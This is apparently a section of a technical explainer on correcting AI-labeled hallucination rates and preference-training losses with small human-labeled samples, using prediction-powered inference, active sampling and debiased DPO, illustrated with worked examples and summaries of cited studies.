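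### Correcting an estimated rate

Suppose a labeler checks $N$ answers by a student model, and both the labeler and a person check a separate random sample of $n$ answers. Let $f$ be 1 if the labeler flags an answer as hallucinated and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the person's verdict in the same form. The prediction-powered estimate of the hallucination rate is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i}_{\text{large AI-labeled set}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)}_{\text{human-labeled sample}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

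The first term is the labeler's own estimate, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the human and AI labels.

Suppose the labeler flags 30% of 10,000 answers, and the sample of 300 looks like this:

| | Labeler flags | Labeler accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds a hallucination | 81 | 30 | 111 |
| Person finds none | 9 | 180 | 189 |

The labeler misses 30 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 9, so the average difference is (30 − 9)/300, or 7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30% + 7% = 37%.

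$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)$ is the share of answers the labeler gets wrong minus the square of the average difference, which is 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125. $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.21/10,000 + 0.125/300 = 0.00044, and the standard error is its square root, 2.1 percentage points.

The 300 human labels alone would also give 37%, but with a standard error of 2.8 points. Matching the standard error of 2.1 points without the AI labeler would take about 530 human labels. The AI labels alone would give a wrong estimate, 30%, despite a standard error of under half a point.

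Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so more AI labels would hardly reduce it. With a million AI labels, the 300 human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 560 human labels would alone, compared with 530 now. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the human sample. In this example, a standard error of one point would require about 1,600 human labels with AI labels and 2,300 without them.

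### When the labeler stops helping

The correction removes the AI labeler's bias on average, however bad the labeler is. But a bad labeler also adds noise, and *PPI++* (2023) points out that the estimate can then be less precise than one from the human labels alone. To prevent this, it multiplies every AI label in the formula by a weight λ. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ its variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. The best λ in the example is 0.74.

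In the table, the true rate stays at 37% while the labeler's quality varies. The last two columns show how many human labels would give the same precision without the labeler.

| Missed, out of 300 | Wrongly flagged, out of 300 | Standard error, λ = 1 (points) | Equivalent human labels, λ = 1 | Equivalent human labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.3 | 1,410 | 1,490 |
| 30 | 9 | 2.1 | 530 | 600 |
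| 50 | 15 | 2.6 | 340 | 410 |
| 70 | 21 | 3.1 | 250 | 330 |

The gain can also disappear as the student improves. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the variance in terms of how often the labeler is right about each kind of answer, which makes this effect easy to calculate. With the error rates from the earlier audit example (70% of hallucinations caught, 5% of correct answers wrongly flagged) and λ = 1, 300 human labels combined with the AI labels give the same precision as about 350 human labels alone when 10% of the student's answers are hallucinated, but only about 110 when 2% are. The best λ raises these figures to about 470 and 350.

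### Choosing which answers people label

A random sample contains few examples of a rare error. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of human labeling vary from one answer to the next, as long as the researchers know each chance. People now label some of the $N$ answers themselves instead of a separate sample, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_i+(Y_i-f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{p_i}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac1N\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathbb{E}\Big[(Y-f)^2\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

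where $p_i$ is the probability that a person labels answer $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person does and 0 if not. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the uneven sampling. If an answer had a 2% chance of being chosen and the labeler got it wrong, the correction counts 50 times.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 answers quote text in the image and that 40% of those 500 are hallucinated. The labeler mislabels 30% of the answers that quote text and 12% of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 13%. The budget is 300 human labels.

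| Sampling plan | Expected human labels on answers with text | Standard error, answers with text (points) | Standard error, all answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every answer | 15 | 14 | 2.1 |
| Half the budget for answers with text | 150 | 4 | 2.7 |

The second plan makes the estimate for answers with text useful, but the overall estimate is then barely better than one from 300 random human labels alone. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which rate they care about. They could also correct the rate separately within each group, which is called stratified prediction-powered inference.

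Zrnic and Candès choose answers for human review mainly by the labeler's uncertainty. For yes/no labels, they set $p_i$ in proportion to the smaller of the labeler's two probabilities. An answer to which the labeler gives a 50% chance of being hallucinated is ten times as likely to go to a person as one to which it gives a 95% chance. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method could save over 80% of the labels that a classical analysis needs.

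This works badly if the labeler is confident when it is wrong. Suppose it confidently accepts a false but plausible claim about a scene, and the answer has only a 0.1% chance of being checked by a person. If it is checked, that mistake counts 1,000 times and moves the estimated rate by 10 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this by measuring how good the uncertainty scores are and mixing in uniform sampling when they are poor.

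Every answer needs some chance of human labeling, which rules out reviewing only the answers that two labelers disagree about.

### A corrected rate leaves the labels unchanged

In the first example, the correction implies that the labeler missed hallucinations in about 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and wrongly flagged about 300 others, but it doesn't identify which answers were mislabeled. The human sample reveals only 39 wrong labels, all in the separate set of 300 answers. If developers build preference pairs from the 10,000 labels, the pairs contain the same mistakes as they would without the correction.

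A corrected rate is still useful for comparing two students or deciding whether training has worked. Researchers often use human labels only to check that a labeler is good enough. In *HALP* (2026), which predicts vision-language models' hallucinations before they answer, three experts labeled 200 examples, and GPT-4's labels matched their consensus on 97% of them. If the six or so disagreements all went the same way in a representative sample, the measured hallucination rate would be off by about three percentage points. That error would be small relative to the highest rate in any application area (46.9%) but large relative to the lowest (5.9%).

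### Corrected training losses

A training loss is also an average, so the same method can correct it without identifying the wrong labels. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, propose the loss

$$L=\frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{\text{all examples}}\ell(\text{AI label})+\frac1n\sum_{\text{human sample}}\big[\ell(\text{human label})-\ell(\text{AI label})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example. Simply pooling the human and AI labels gives the same formula with $1/(N+n)$ in place of $1/n$. With 300 human and 10,000 AI labels, pooling gives the human labels only 3% of the weight, so the labeler's bias remains almost intact. The corrected loss has the right average even if the labeler is poor. Zhu and colleagues report better results than standard self-training on image classification and on detecting objects in driving data.

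In DPO, each example is a pair of answers, and the label indicates which one is better. When the human and AI labels agree, the correction is zero. When they disagree, the pair gets a weight of $(N+n)/n$ with the human label and a negative weight of almost the same size with the AI label. With 300 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, these weights are about 34 and −33.

An ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero, but the corrected loss on a disputed pair can fall without limit as the student's preference for the human's choice grows. A large model could therefore lower the total loss by memorizing a few disputed pairs, including any that the person got wrong.

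Three studies from 2026 test corrected losses on preference pairs:

- Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, train models that generate pictures from text. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labels most of the pairs. They put equal numbers of human- and AI-labeled pairs in each training batch, which reduces the multiplier to 2.
- Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, train text-only models. They also reweight the human-labeled pairs when another model wrote the answers, so that the correction fits the answers the AI labeled.
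- Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, also train text-only models. They deliberately leave some of the labeler's bias in place to reduce noise.

The table shows one main result from each. "Trusted" labels are the ones each study treats as correct.

| Study and measure | Trusted share | Trusted labels only | Pooled labels | Corrected loss | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
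| Pham and colleagues, predicted appeal of pictures (PickScore, SDXL model) | 25% | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| Xia and colleagues, win rate of summaries | 20% | – | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Frankel and colleagues, accuracy on held-out pairs | 5% | 64% | 67% | 72% | – |

Pham and colleagues almost matched training on 5,000 human labels by using 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 83% of these pairs. On a second dataset, where it agreed on about 93%, the correction barely changed this score, as expected when there is less bias to remove. Human judges preferred the corrected model's pictures to the pooled model's for visual quality in 57% of comparisons, excluding ties. For following the prompt, which is closer to hallucination, the figure was 53% and not statistically significant.

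Claude Haiku 5.5, not people, provided the trusted labels for the summaries, and Xia and colleagues had made the AI labeler favor long summaries. The reweighting contributed only 0.6 points. It could also be difficult to use on image descriptions because the weights can become very large. If the student assigns each of 64 words a probability 10% higher than the original writer did, the weight for one answer is about 450, and the weights for the two answers in a pair are multiplied together.

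Frankel and colleagues start from the fact that the human sample limits how much noise an unbiased correction can avoid. If $B$ is the labeler's bias in the training gradient and $V$ is the lowest variance possible for an unbiased correction with unlimited AI labels, the best fraction of the bias to remove is $B^2/(B^2+V)$. When $B^2 = V$, removing half the bias gives half the expected squared error of removing all or none of it. In the experiment in the table, an earlier unbiased method reached 69%.

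That experiment flipped 10% of the labels at random, which is easier to handle than a consistent bias. Another of their experiments used an untrained model as the labeler, and it agreed with people half the time, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy still rose from 66% with human labels alone to 71%, so at least some of the method's benefit must come from something other than the information in the model's labels, such as smoother training.

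No one seems to have tested any of these losses on vision-language models that describe images. A test would also need different human data from RLHF-V's, which pairs each answer with its human correction. Those pairs aren't a random sample of the pairs that the AI labels. The statistical correction compares human and AI judgments of the same pairs, so people would have to choose between two of the student's own answers.

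### Assumptions

**Random sampling.** The human-labeled answers must come from the same student model and the same kinds of prompts as the AI-labeled ones, or the researchers must know how to reweight them. Letting annotators skip hard cases breaks this assumption, because the AI labeler probably makes more mistakes on those cases.

The method treats human labels as truth, so any errors in them carry over into the estimate. If people miss one in ten hallucinated answers and flag no correct answers as hallucinated, an estimate of 37% corresponds to a true rate of 41%. That difference is as large as two standard errors, but the standard error doesn't account for it.

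A labeler trained on the same human labels used to correct it will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. To avoid this, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) trains several versions of the labeler, each without part of the human sample, and uses the part left out to correct that version. In the picture experiments, the correction helped least when the model being trained had produced its own labels.

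**The correction assumes an unchanged student.** Suppose training lowers the true hallucination rate in the first example from 37% to 20%, and the labeler still catches 73% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The labeler would then flag about 18% of answers. Adding the old correction of 7 points gives 25%, which makes the training look less effective than it was. The right correction would be under 2 points, but only new human labels would show that.

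The error could also be in the opposite direction. Training on the labeler's verdicts mostly removes the errors the labeler can detect, so it may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Drawing 300 new human labels in each of RLAIF-V's four rounds would require 1,200 in total. Methods that update the student continuously need trusted labels even more often. Frankel and colleagues used such a method for mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, but people would have to check image descriptions.
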